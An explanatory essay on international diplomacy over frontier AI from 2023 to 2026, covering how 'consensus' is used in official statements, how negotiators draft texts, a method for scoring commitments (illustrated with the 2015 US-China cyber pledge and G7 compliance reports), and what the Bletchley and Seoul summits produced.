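# Seeking consensus on frontier AI: what international dialogues set out to do and what they delivered

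## What "seek consensus" means in diplomacy, and where AI talks have used it

Since 2023 governments have regularly discussed the risks and uses of advanced artificial intelligence. They have met at a series of AI summits (the first at Bletchley Park in England), at the United Nations, in direct talks between the United States and China and between the United Kingdom and China, and in smaller groups such as the G7 (seven large industrial democracies). Many of these talks concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. The boundary of this category is not always public. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a classified process that the United States set up in June 2026 to designate "covered frontier models".

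Most of the meetings end with a promise to keep talking. In one version, the parties pledge to "strengthen exchanges, deepen discussions and seek consensus". This reads like a translation of Chinese official prose, but the exact wording has no established first speaker, date or Chinese original, so it is safest to treat it as an example of this kind of phrase rather than as a quotation.

Chinese officials used similar phrases about AI in 2024 and 2026. Premier Li Qiang called for "in-depth discussions and consensus-building among countries" when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2024). On 5 June 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the core purpose of China's AI proposals was to "build consensus through dialogue, deepen cooperation" (Global Times, *AI is not the exclusive domain of major powers*, 2026).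 Six weeks later, her colleague Lin Jian promised "candid exchanges with all parties" that would "build consensus" (Global Times, 2026).

The Chinese behind such lines often uses the verb 凝聚, to gather or condense. An early example is 通过对话与合作凝聚共识, "build consensus through dialogue and cooperation", in *全球人工智能治理倡议*, the Global AI Governance Initiative that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2023. The English text, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), also uses "build". "Seek" would be 寻求, which is weaker because one can seek a thing indefinitely. Without the original, we can't tell whether "seek consensus" translates 寻求 or softens 凝聚.

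The vocabulary also appears outside China. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the 2025 Paris summit as intended to continue Bletchley's work on "building global consensus".

### What each verb commits a government to

A government that promises to strengthen exchanges has agreed to stay in contact, and normally to meet again, but it has not agreed when, at what level or about what. On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, another Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, whether talks between Beijing and Washington were enough to govern AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports his reply that China upholds the UN as the main channel and is also "willing to maintain communication and exchanges" with Washington. The Chinese phrase is 保持沟通交流, which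 a state can honour with phone calls alone (Xinhua, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*, 2026).

Past promises of this kind give some reason for caution. The US and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and had not held a second two years later, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary on the planned dialogue, warned that without common objectives the talks could become a forum for "ritual airing of grievances".

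Chinese officials also use "coordination", which goes further than exchange because it implies that each side will adjust its actions in response to the other's. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump that their countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He named no action that either country would take.

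To "deepen discussions" can mean adding topics to the agenda or covering fewer topics in more detail. In CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, Chen Xu, who chaired the 2026 officials' meetings of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, described in-depth discussions on "a wide range of issues" and said members had taken up the role of data in AI growth for the first time. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, took the narrower approach, proposing that the next US–China round settle what counts as a "major risk" and which AI incidents the two governments must report, and how quickly. Only the second kind of deepening can lead to an obligation, because negotiators must define an incident before they can draft a duty to report it.

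A timetable also makes it easier to check what talks deliver. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) advised the UN against two days of scripted national statements at the first session of its Global Dialogue, in July 2026. It suggested using the months before the second session, in May 2027, to "deepen deliberations" and prepare more structured inputs. An outsider can check in May 2027 whether those inputs exist.

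Seeking consensus means working towards a text, or at least a position that the parties can describe as common. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct (to try) from an obligation of result (to succeed), and a promise to seek consensus is at most an obligation of conduct. It sets no deadline, and a government can keep it by negotiating for years without agreeing to anything. The promise also leaves open what would count as consensus, and this matters because officials use the word in at least two quite different senses.

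### Consensus, unanimity and "the important consensus"

In international organisations, consensus means that a body adopts a text without a vote because no participant formally objects. Under the World Trade Organization's founding agreement, for example, members have decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. Delegations don't have to support the text, so one that dislikes it can let it pass and then read out a statement distancing its government from parts of it.

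Unanimity is more demanding than consensus, since every participant must positively agree. Voting is less demanding, since a majority can overrule the rest, and it puts each state's position on record. In the UN General Assembly, most decisions need a simple majority, and important ones, such as those on peace and security, need two thirds. A single objector there can prevent consensus, but the text can still pass because its sponsors can call a vote. A summit usually has no voting rule, so one determined government can hold up the whole document unless the host is willing to go ahead without that government.

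Official accounts often blur consensus and unanimity. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. A Chinese representative later said, in a speech published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that the Assembly had adopted it "by consensus". Guo used the equivalent Chinese term, 协商一致通过, in October 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026). But Shanghai Municipal Government's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) describes the adoption as "unanimous", and China's foreign minister, Wang (2024), in *推动普惠发展，弥合智能鸿沟*, used 一致通过, which readers would normally also take to mean unanimous. Wang put the number of co-sponsors at 143. The UN has 193 members, so about fifty governments did no more than refrain from objecting. That is a respectable result for a resolution, but well short of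 active agreement among all 193 governments.

The other sense comes from the Chinese word 共识, literally "shared understanding". Chinese officials apply it to any point on which two leaders have agreed, however small, and the points can be counted. This is why Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses a plural verb when it reports that "The consensus were reached" during Xi's visit. The bulletin is about the AI dialogue and incident channel (a line for warning each other of serious AI events) that the two presidents agreed in September 2026. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese account of the Geneva meeting, describes both sides as committed to implementing "the important consensus" that their presidents had reached in San Francisco. According to Global Times (2023), the presidents' agreement on AI there was to start government talks, so the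 Geneva meeting itself implemented the consensus. Chinese leaders also use the phrase with other partners. In Beijing Review (2025), a Chinese envoy tells President Emmanuel Macron that China will implement the important consensus between their two countries.

An adjective before "consensus" can also indicate which meaning is intended. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo calls for a global framework built on "broad-based consensus". This cannot be the procedural meaning, because procedural consensus only requires that nobody objects and so has no degrees. Broad consensus is a political judgement, made by the speaker, about how much support is enough.

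### The kinds of text

Whether a text is binding is a separate question from how a body adopts it. A text is binding if its parties intend it to create obligations under international law. Its title does not settle the question, since a treaty may be called a convention, protocol or agreement. States usually sign a treaty first and become bound only when they ratify it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty of this type.

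Nearly everything else in AI diplomacy is non-binding. General Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations, and a resolution that passes by consensus is no more binding than one that passes by vote. Summit declarations are political statements. Where such a text gives views or intentions but obliges no named actor to do a specified thing, it is a declaratory text. (A non-binding text can still be exact about who does what, and the firmness of a commitment needs a test of its own.)

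Endorsement is a state's or company's decision to put its name to a finished text. It differs from consensus because the text doesn't need everyone's support. If ten of sixty governments refuse to endorse a declaration, it still stands with fifty names, and the ten are simply not listed. Endorsement also allows for awkward cases. Tanner and colleagues note that when new partners joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains for chips and AI, Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement.

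A chair's statement is a summary that the host issues alone. Even an accurate and detailed one does not bind the participants, and a government that dislikes a sentence in it can truthfully say it never agreed to it. Chen's announcement in November 2026 that APEC members had reached "an important consensus" on AI has the same standing unless the point appears in a text that the members adopted.

A read-out is one government's published account of a meeting. When two governments issue no joint text, outsiders have only their read-outs, which can differ. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the two sides described the outcomes in similar terms, except that the White House wrote of "super intelligence" where the Chinese ministry wrote of AI. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to its wording. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* sets out both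 versions. After the Shenzhen meeting two months later, the American account was slower to appear. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, relying on the Chinese read-out, reports that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. Xinhua's English report, however, attributes the sentence about AI to Xi alone. The only thing it reports that "the two sides agreed" to do is draw up an action plan for the relationship in general.

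### How negotiators arrive at a text

The host usually writes the first draft or, for a UN resolution, the lead sponsor does. This gives the drafter an advantage, because it chooses the headings and default wording, and every other government must work to change them. Drafters rely heavily on what diplomats call agreed language, meaning sentences taken from earlier texts, because a government can hardly object to words it has already accepted. This is a large part of why the same phrases recur across AI documents.

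Delegations then propose changes, and the chair puts disputed words in square brackets. A line on AI incidents might, to take an invented example, look like this halfway through:

> Participants [shall] [should] notify [one another] [affected governments] of [serious] AI incidents [within 72 hours] [in a timely manner].

Each pair of brackets marks a disagreement, and the text is ready when all the brackets are gone. Negotiators can remove them by trading, so that one side gets "serious" and the other gets "72 hours". More often they look for words that neither side minds: "Participants recognise the importance of sharing information on AI incidents in a timely manner, as appropriate." This wording doesn't require anyone to report an incident. "Recognise the importance of" has replaced both "shall" and "should", and "as appropriate" leaves the decision to each government. Negotiators can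 also delete the line altogether, in which case the public never learns that it existed.

This kind of ambiguity is often deliberate. A well-known example is Security Council resolution 242 of 1967. The English version calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without saying all of them, while the French version has "des territoires", which can be read as all the territories. This ambiguity let the Council adopt the resolution unanimously, and governments have argued over it ever since. The word "incident" may raise the same problem in AI talks. In comments printed by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text for the US–China channel defines an incident (for example, the theft of a model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash) and specifies who would take the call in each capital. Vague wording may be necessary to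 get a channel at all, but it postpones the argument over what the text means until someone needs to use the channel.

Once the draft looks stable, the chair may put it under a silence procedure. The chair circulates the text with a deadline, often one to three days away, and the text stands unless someone objects in time. The General Assembly took decisions this way, with a minimum of 72 hours, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting in person in 2020. To object, a delegation has to "break silence" by name, against a text that everyone else appears ready to accept. Small delegations with a backlog can miss the deadline and consent by accident. The result is still consensus in the strict sense, which requires only that no one objects.

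If a participant breaks silence and further bargaining fails, the host must drop the disputed paragraph, open the text for endorsement and accept that some participants will not endorse it, or issue a chair's statement. Papua New Guinea issued a statement in its own name as host of APEC in 2018, after a dispute over trade language kept the leaders from agreeing on a declaration.

### The processes from 2023 to 2026

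Exchange was the theme from the start. At Bletchley Park, China's delegation called for "exchange and cooperation" on AI safety, as Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023) reported. The latest date in the table is a planned one, taken from UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The entries for June and July 2026 follow Tanner and colleagues.

| Date | Participants | Stated aim | Form of the result |
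|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | G7 (Hiroshima process) | Common principles for AI developers | Voluntary principles and code of conduct |
| Nov 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, Bletchley Park | Shared understanding of frontier AI risks | Declaration |
| Nov 2023 | US and Chinese presidents, near San Francisco | Start government talks on AI | Leaders' agreement, separate read-outs |
| Mar 2024 | UN General Assembly | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Resolution by consensus |
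| May 2024 | US and China, Geneva | Exchange views on AI risks | Separate read-outs |
| May 2024 | Governments and companies, Seoul | AI safety, innovation, inclusivity | Declaration, ministerial statement, company pledges |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly | Cooperation on AI capacity-building | Resolution by consensus |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe and partners | AI consistent with human rights and democracy | Treaty, binding on states that ratify |
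| Sept 2024 | UN member states, New York | Digital cooperation, including AI | Global Digital Compact, non-binding |
| Feb 2025 | Governments and organisations, Paris | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI | Statement; the US and UK did not sign |
| May 2025 | UK and China | "Continued exchanges" | Read-out from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Aug 2025 | UN General Assembly | Set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Resolution by consensus |
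| Feb 2026 | Governments and organisations, New Delhi | Wider access to AI and its benefits | Declaration |
| May 2026 | US and Chinese presidents, Beijing | Hold a government dialogue on AI | Leaders' agreement, reported by each side |
| June 2026 | G7 and guests, Évian | Child safety online, AI supply chains | Leaders' declarations |
| June 2026 | US and 34 other countries, Washington | Pro-growth approach to AI | Joint statement |
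| July 2026 | UN member states and others, Geneva | Global dialogue on AI governance | Plenary debates; second session due May 2027 |
| July 2026 | 29 signatory countries, Shanghai | Found a World AI Cooperation Organization | Signed agreement |
| Sept 2026 | US and Chinese trade teams | Discuss AI within the trade talks | Chinese account in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) |
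| Sept 2026 | US and Chinese presidents, Washington | Exchange views; open an incident channel | Separate read-outs |
| 19 Nov 2026 | US and Chinese presidents, Shenzhen | "Strengthen communication and coordination" | Chinese read-out |
| 27 Nov 2026 | US and China | Next round of the AI dialogue | Planned meeting |

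## How to tell a working commitment from a declaration

Knowing that a meeting ended in a resolution or a read-out doesn't tell an outsider whether any government now has to do something. To find out, it helps to go through the text and its aftermath in a fixed order:

1. Write down the stated aim, in the words officials used before the meeting. Afterwards they have a motive to describe whatever they achieved as what they came for.
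2. Find each sentence with an operative verb, meaning a verb by which a party undertakes something ("will notify", "agree to establish"). Set aside the sentences that only welcome, note or recognise.
3. For each sentence that remains, ask who must do what, by when, and with what money, staff or authority.
4. Ask who interprets the sentence if the parties disagree about it, and who checks whether they keep it.
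5. After the deadline, look for the deed. If the text has no deadline, choose a date in advance, such as the next meeting of the same group.
6. Ask whether the deed would have happened anyway.

Anyone can do the first four steps on the day the text comes out, but the last two need evidence from other sources and can take years.

### Scoring the text

The questions about the text follow a well-known scheme from international relations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides how law-like an international arrangement is into three parts. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes about it.

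How binding a commitment is, how precise it is and how much authority it gives outside bodies are all matters of degree, and each can vary without the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives outside bodies almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security in Europe, is explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. Abbott and colleagues rate the G7 low on all three, in the same row of their classification as spheres of influence.

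On a strictly legal measure of obligation, nearly every text in AI diplomacy would get the lowest mark, so the scale here includes a middle mark for political promises.

| Score | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The text gives views or hopes, or disclaims any duty | Nobody could say whether a party had complied | The parties judge themselves, alone or in a joint committee |
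| 1 | A party makes a political promise to act, or a weak legal one | The act is recognisable, but the date, the amount or a key term is open | An outside body may monitor, report or recommend |
| 2 | The text binds the party in law, without a broad way out | Actor, act and any date are all clear | An outside body can inspect or rule, and the parties must accept it |

A sentence that scores at least 1 on both obligation and precision is a working commitment, even if no one later keeps it. Any other sentence is declaratory. A working commitment doesn't require delegation, because governments can monitor each other, but without delegation outsiders will depend largely on what the parties choose to publish.

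The three numbers are best kept separate, because a binding treaty article too vague to apply and a precise promise with no legal force could have similar totals even though they fail in different ways. Abbott and colleagues similarly ask readers to treat their own ranking as indicative.

The promise to "strengthen exchanges, deepen discussions and seek consensus" scores 1 for obligation if a named government makes it. It scores 0 for delegation and 0 for precision, because no conduct short of walking out would clearly break it. Abbott and colleagues observe that many agreements similarly call on states to "negotiate" or "consult" without laying down a procedure, and that some provisions are too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance. Adding "at vice-ministerial level, in Geneva, before 31 March" would raise the precision score to 2 for the meeting, but it would not bring the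 parties closer to consensus.

Putting a weakly worded commitment in a treaty may add little to its force. The founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund requires members to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies and to "seek to promote" stability, which Abbott and colleagues regard as at best a weak legal obligation. It would score 1 on the scale above. The same goes for a duty with a broad condition attached, such as the climate convention's requirement that parties act after considering their own national priorities and circumstances.

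A low score describes the text and is not necessarily a criticism of its drafters. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who wrote the original paper with three others, argued in a companion article on hard and soft law that looser arrangements may work better for parties with diverse interests.

Delivery should be recorded separately from the score for a commitment's text. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legalization because including it would have made it impossible to ask whether firmer law produces more compliance. For the same reason, the delivery entry should be in words (done, partly done, not done, too early to tell), with a date and the evidence, so that nobody adds it to the text's score.

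### How the G7 scorecards work, and why easy promises do well

The G7 Research Group, a network of academics, students and professionals run from the University of Toronto, has done something like step 5 every year since 1996. It adapted its method from work by George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels on the economic promises of earlier summits.

Its current rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A sentence counts as a commitment if it is discrete, reasonably precise, politically binding and about the future, and commits the members themselves. Analysts judge whether it is politically binding largely by the verb. "Agree", "pledge" and "will" qualify, while "welcome", "urge" and "recognize the importance" do not. "Seek" also qualifies, which seems generous. But a promise to seek consensus would probably fail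 on precision, because under the manual, aims such as "peace" or "prosperity" are usually too general on their own.

Analysts then search public sources for what each member did after the summit. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for a failure to comply or an action against the commitment. The group converts the average score, *x*, into a percentage using the formula 50 × (1 + *x*). *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an average of +0.61, or 80%, for the summit that Canada hosted in June 2025. The conversion gives substantial credit for unfinished work, since a government that started work on every commitment and completed none would score 50%.

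The 80% average covers the 20 of the summit's 148 commitments that the group chose as priorities, so it may not hold for the rest. The group, then called the G8 Research Group, monitored a similarly small share of earlier commitments, 313 of the 2,875 that leaders made between 1996 and 2011.

A more basic weakness is that an easy promise can score as well as a hard one, or better. In the Kananaskis results, all eight members (the seven countries and the European Union) received full marks for continuing "to work with" developing countries on infrastructure. It is hard to see how a large government could have failed. The lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, including a set of minimum criteria. No member got +1 for it and three got −1. The gap may have less to do with effort than with how much each promise required. The group even gave a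 score, 81%, to the leaders' statement that they "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East".

Dobson (2026), in *G7 France*, a volume by members of the group, found the same thing in development policy, where high compliance consistently came from "low-cost actions directly within leaders' control".

The averages are less clear-cut. The Global Governance Program now proposes to adjust for ambition by sorting commitments by their verbs. Promises to do more than before ("adopt", "promote", "dismantle") count as high ambition, and promises to continue, support or consider count as low. The manual then halves the low group's scores. In the interim results for Kananaskis, the high group averaged 78% and the low group 35%. The manual calls it odd that the harder promises did so much better, but the low group averaged about 70% before its scores were halved, so the two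 groups were fairly close.

This doesn't fix the problem with the scores, because a verb is a poor guide to how difficult a promise is to keep. The promise to promote investment in quantum technology scored 100%, although "promote" counts as high ambition, while the promise to develop a roadmap came last, although "develop a roadmap" counts as low ambition. Asking who must produce what would have ranked the roadmap as the more demanding promise, since anyone can check whether a roadmap exists, while almost any grant programme counts as promoting investment.

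Governments seem to comply slightly more often when commitments are more detailed. Kulik (2026), in *G7 France*, reports 76% compliance for gender commitments that include wording on how to carry them out or similar aids, and 73% for those without. The chapter on digital and AI commitments in *G7 France* (2026) reports average compliance of 74% across 22 assessed commitments, just below the 78% for all subjects. Such figures are useful for comparing members or years under the same rules, but they can't show that a summit caused a government to act, because the three-point scale doesn't distinguish actions the government would have taken anyway.

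### The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft

A September 2015 agreement between the United States and China illustrates all six steps. Its wording was fairly specific, and a private company had been counting the kind of conduct the agreement was meant to stop.

President Barack Obama made the American aim public on 16 September 2015, when he called the alleged Chinese theft of trade secrets by hacking "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days later, he and President Xi Jinping announced a pledge, recorded in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The Chinese list of outcomes in China Daily (2015) closely follows the American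 text, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also reported the pledge under the heading of "important consensus", so the two sides had no basic disagreement about what they had promised.

The cyber section contains several undertakings, and they score differently:

| Undertaking | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither government steals trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
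| Timely replies to requests for help with malicious cyber activity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Common effort to promote norms of state behaviour | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A senior experts group on those norms | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A high-level dialogue, first by the end of 2015, then twice a year | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A hotline for problems with the requests | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pledges all score 1 for obligation because they were political promises outside any treaty. The main pledge also scores 1 for precision. It describes a recognisable act, but "knowingly" and "with the intent" make a breach depend on what officials knew and wanted, which the other side can seldom see. Xi had used broader words in Seattle three days earlier. As Herb Lin, a scholar of cyber policy, pointed out, Xi said there that the Chinese government would not take part in, encourage or support the theft of commercial secrets by anyone.

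The text doesn't define "timely" in hours or days, although a government that never answered would plainly be in breach. The dialogue scores 2 because the text names the American co-chairs, the Chinese ministries and the deadline. The EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* (2015), an early think-tank assessment, called the 2015 meeting the "most measurable commitment". Every commitment scores 0 for delegation. The dialogue would review how well each side answered requests, but its only members would be the two governments.

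The most precise sentence concerned a meeting, and it is easy to check that the two sides held it in Washington on 1 December 2015, a month before the deadline. The sentence that bore directly on Obama's aim was harder to check.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, is the best-known evidence on the theft itself. It examines 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of these intrusions, 182 hit networks in the United States.

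A Washington Post article reposted in China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016) reported more than 60 active Chinese intrusions in February 2013. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, a fall of more than 90%. These figures count the intrusions active in a given month, so a long one presumably counts several times. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that private security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

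FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, so the pledge cannot have begun it, even though comparing 2014 with 2016 makes the pledge look like a great success. The company lists several other causes. Xi was reorganising the military and centralising its cyber units, and his anti-corruption campaign was targeting officials who used state resources for their own ends. Reports by security companies, including the predecessor to FireEye's, had publicly exposed Chinese units. In May 2014 the US Department of Justice indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against hackers, and by September there were widespread reports that his government was considering using them against China.

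FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that someone might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016), a technology site's reading of FireEye's chart, puts intrusions after the agreement at about ten a month and still falling. If that is roughly right, most of the fall from the 2014 peak had happened by the first months of the agreement, and the pledge could have prevented only a few intrusions a month after that.

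The pledge could have deepened a decline that was already under way, but so could the threat of sanctions that preceded it. Separating the two effects would take a comparison that the published figures don't offer, such as one between commercial theft, which the pledge covered, and ordinary spying on governments, which it did not. FireEye describes one group that stopped breaking into American organisations and moved on to victims in Taiwan, India and Japan. The group's American break-ins ran only through 2014, so it too seems to have changed course before the pledge to Washington existed.

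The count also covers more than the pledge did. It includes any successful entry into a network, while the pledge concerned theft by or with the help of a government for commercial gain. FireEye couldn't always tell whether a group worked for the state, and it noted that some stolen material, such as navigation technology, could serve military and commercial purposes equally well. It found 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015, but in several of these cases it saw no data leave the network. The figures also depend on what FireEye could see through its customers and sensors, and more careful hackers would have been harder to find. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary raises the possibility that Beijing always intended to continue commercial espionage and merely wanted to stop getting caught.

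In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. In the same remarks, he said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*. Bloomberg's *China violating cyber agreement with U.S., NSA official says* adds that he dated the deterioration to the previous year. Joyce spoke for one of the parties, and FireEye's series ends in 2016, so it can't be used to check what he said about 2018.

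The data don't justify counting the pledge as fulfilled. Detected intrusions fell by more than 90%, but the pledge did not start that decline, though it may have prolonged it. The figures can't establish whether China complied in 2015 and 2016, because they don't include who ordered each intrusion or why. By the American account, any restraint lasted about two years.

 for the main pledge; "unclear to 2017, then broken according to the United States" is about as much as the evidence supports.

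### Where the test misleads

A vague text can create a useful body or lead to a stronger agreement. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was binding, but most of its commitments were general exhortations, so it would score 0 or 1 on precision. Two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, with detailed rules on the substances that destroy ozone, and later a procedure for dealing with members that failed to comply. Someone who scored the convention only in 1986 would have missed these additions, which account for most of its importance.

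Institutions can also do more than their mandates specify. Abbott and colleagues mention the High Commissioner on National Minorities, an office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Its formal mandate covered only preventing conflict, but in practice the commissioner pressed governments to respect legal and non-legal norms. When a text creates a body, the body's staff, budget and output are therefore worth recording for some years, however the founding sentence scored.

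The opposite mistake is to trust a precise text too much. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men. That precise limit made a breach easy to recognize, but it didn't stop Hitler from openly announcing a far larger army in 1935.

A precise rule is also not necessarily more demanding than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may slow them to 40, while a limit of 55 changes nothing. Negotiators can likewise promise, with exact dates and quantities, what their governments already do. Such a promise would score well on both its text and its delivery, and readers could tell that it changed nothing only by asking what the governments would have done without it.

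Finally, the scores cover only what the parties publish. Two governments may agree on contact points or technical definitions in a confidential annex, and the public text will then show less than they agreed to. They may also hint at an annex that contains very little. The fair score for delivery is "unknown" until part of the annex becomes public or an official visibly uses it.

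## The Bletchley and Seoul summits: agreement on risk and the bodies that followed

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November 2023, suits the six-step test because the host had published its aims two months earlier. On 4 September the UK government (2023) promised "practical next steps to address risks from frontier AI" and a roadmap for longer-term action. Its summit page also referred to "rapid, targeted measures". The government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre summit engagement* used softer wording, giving the aim as to "explore and build consensus on targeted international action".

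The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* kept the agenda narrow, confining the talks to harms most likely to arise at the frontier, plus a few from specialised systems with dangerous abilities. In practice this meant misuse, such as making biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. Before the summit began, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported critics' calls to look beyond frontier AI. But the narrow scope probably made it easier to include governments that would never have agreed on surveillance or free speech.

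China was the most important of these. Members of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's own party objected to inviting it, but he argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. The UK then divided the summit in two. China took part in the first day and joined the declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met the leading companies to discuss testing models before release.

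### What the Bletchley Declaration commits anyone to

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. Its main achievement is a shared description of the danger. The governments accept that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and single out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China had not previously endorsed a joint statement of this kind about AI.

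Step 2 of the test sets aside most of the verbs, such as "affirm", "welcome", "recognise" and "note". The strongest verb is "resolve", which appears four times. The table gives scores for three of the sentences that use it and for two others that might look like promises.

| Wording | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
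| "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "resolve to sustain an inclusive global dialogue" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about how they handle harmful capabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "look forward to meeting again in 2024" | 0 | 2 | 0 |

None of these sentences scores at least 1 on both obligation and precision, so the declaration contains no working commitment. The only sentence with a date expresses a hope, although governments did meet again in Seoul six months later. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, including once in the central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

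The declaration's omissions are easier to see when it is compared with the UK's own aims. It has no roadmap, doesn't say what level of risk would be too high, and doesn't require governments to test models or warn other countries of accidents. It also leaves out military uses of AI. It goes beyond the UK's agenda in one respect, with a paragraph on bias, privacy, transparency and similar concerns, presumably because many delegations cared more about these than about catastrophe.

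The UK government (2023) nevertheless called the result a "world-first agreement", and its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described it as "recognising a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". The second description is fair but limited, because the governments agreed on the risks and left decisions about how to address them for later.

The more practical results came from outside the declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a separate chair's statement, records that the countries present would support an independent "State of the Science" report. Before the summit, the UK also launched its own AI Safety Institute, which it called the world's first, according to a ministerial letter published by the UK Parliament. On the second day, several companies agreed to let governments test models before release.

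Developers were slow to keep that last promise. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four leading developers had yet to give the UK institute the access they had agreed to. The promise did lead to some testing, and by the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But the companies still decided which models to provide and when.

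### Three texts in Seoul

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced a leaders' declaration with an annexed statement of intent, a longer ministerial statement, and a set of company promises. The government texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and the company text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents.

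| | Leaders' declaration and annex | Ministerial statement | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 16 companies, with 4 more later |
| China | Not a signatory | Took part in the talks, not a signatory | One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai |
| Others missing | Most Bletchley countries, including India and Brazil | Brazil and Ireland, both at Bletchley | Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Baidu |
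| Most concrete passage | A "shared ambition" to build a network of institutes | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk | A promise to publish safety frameworks |
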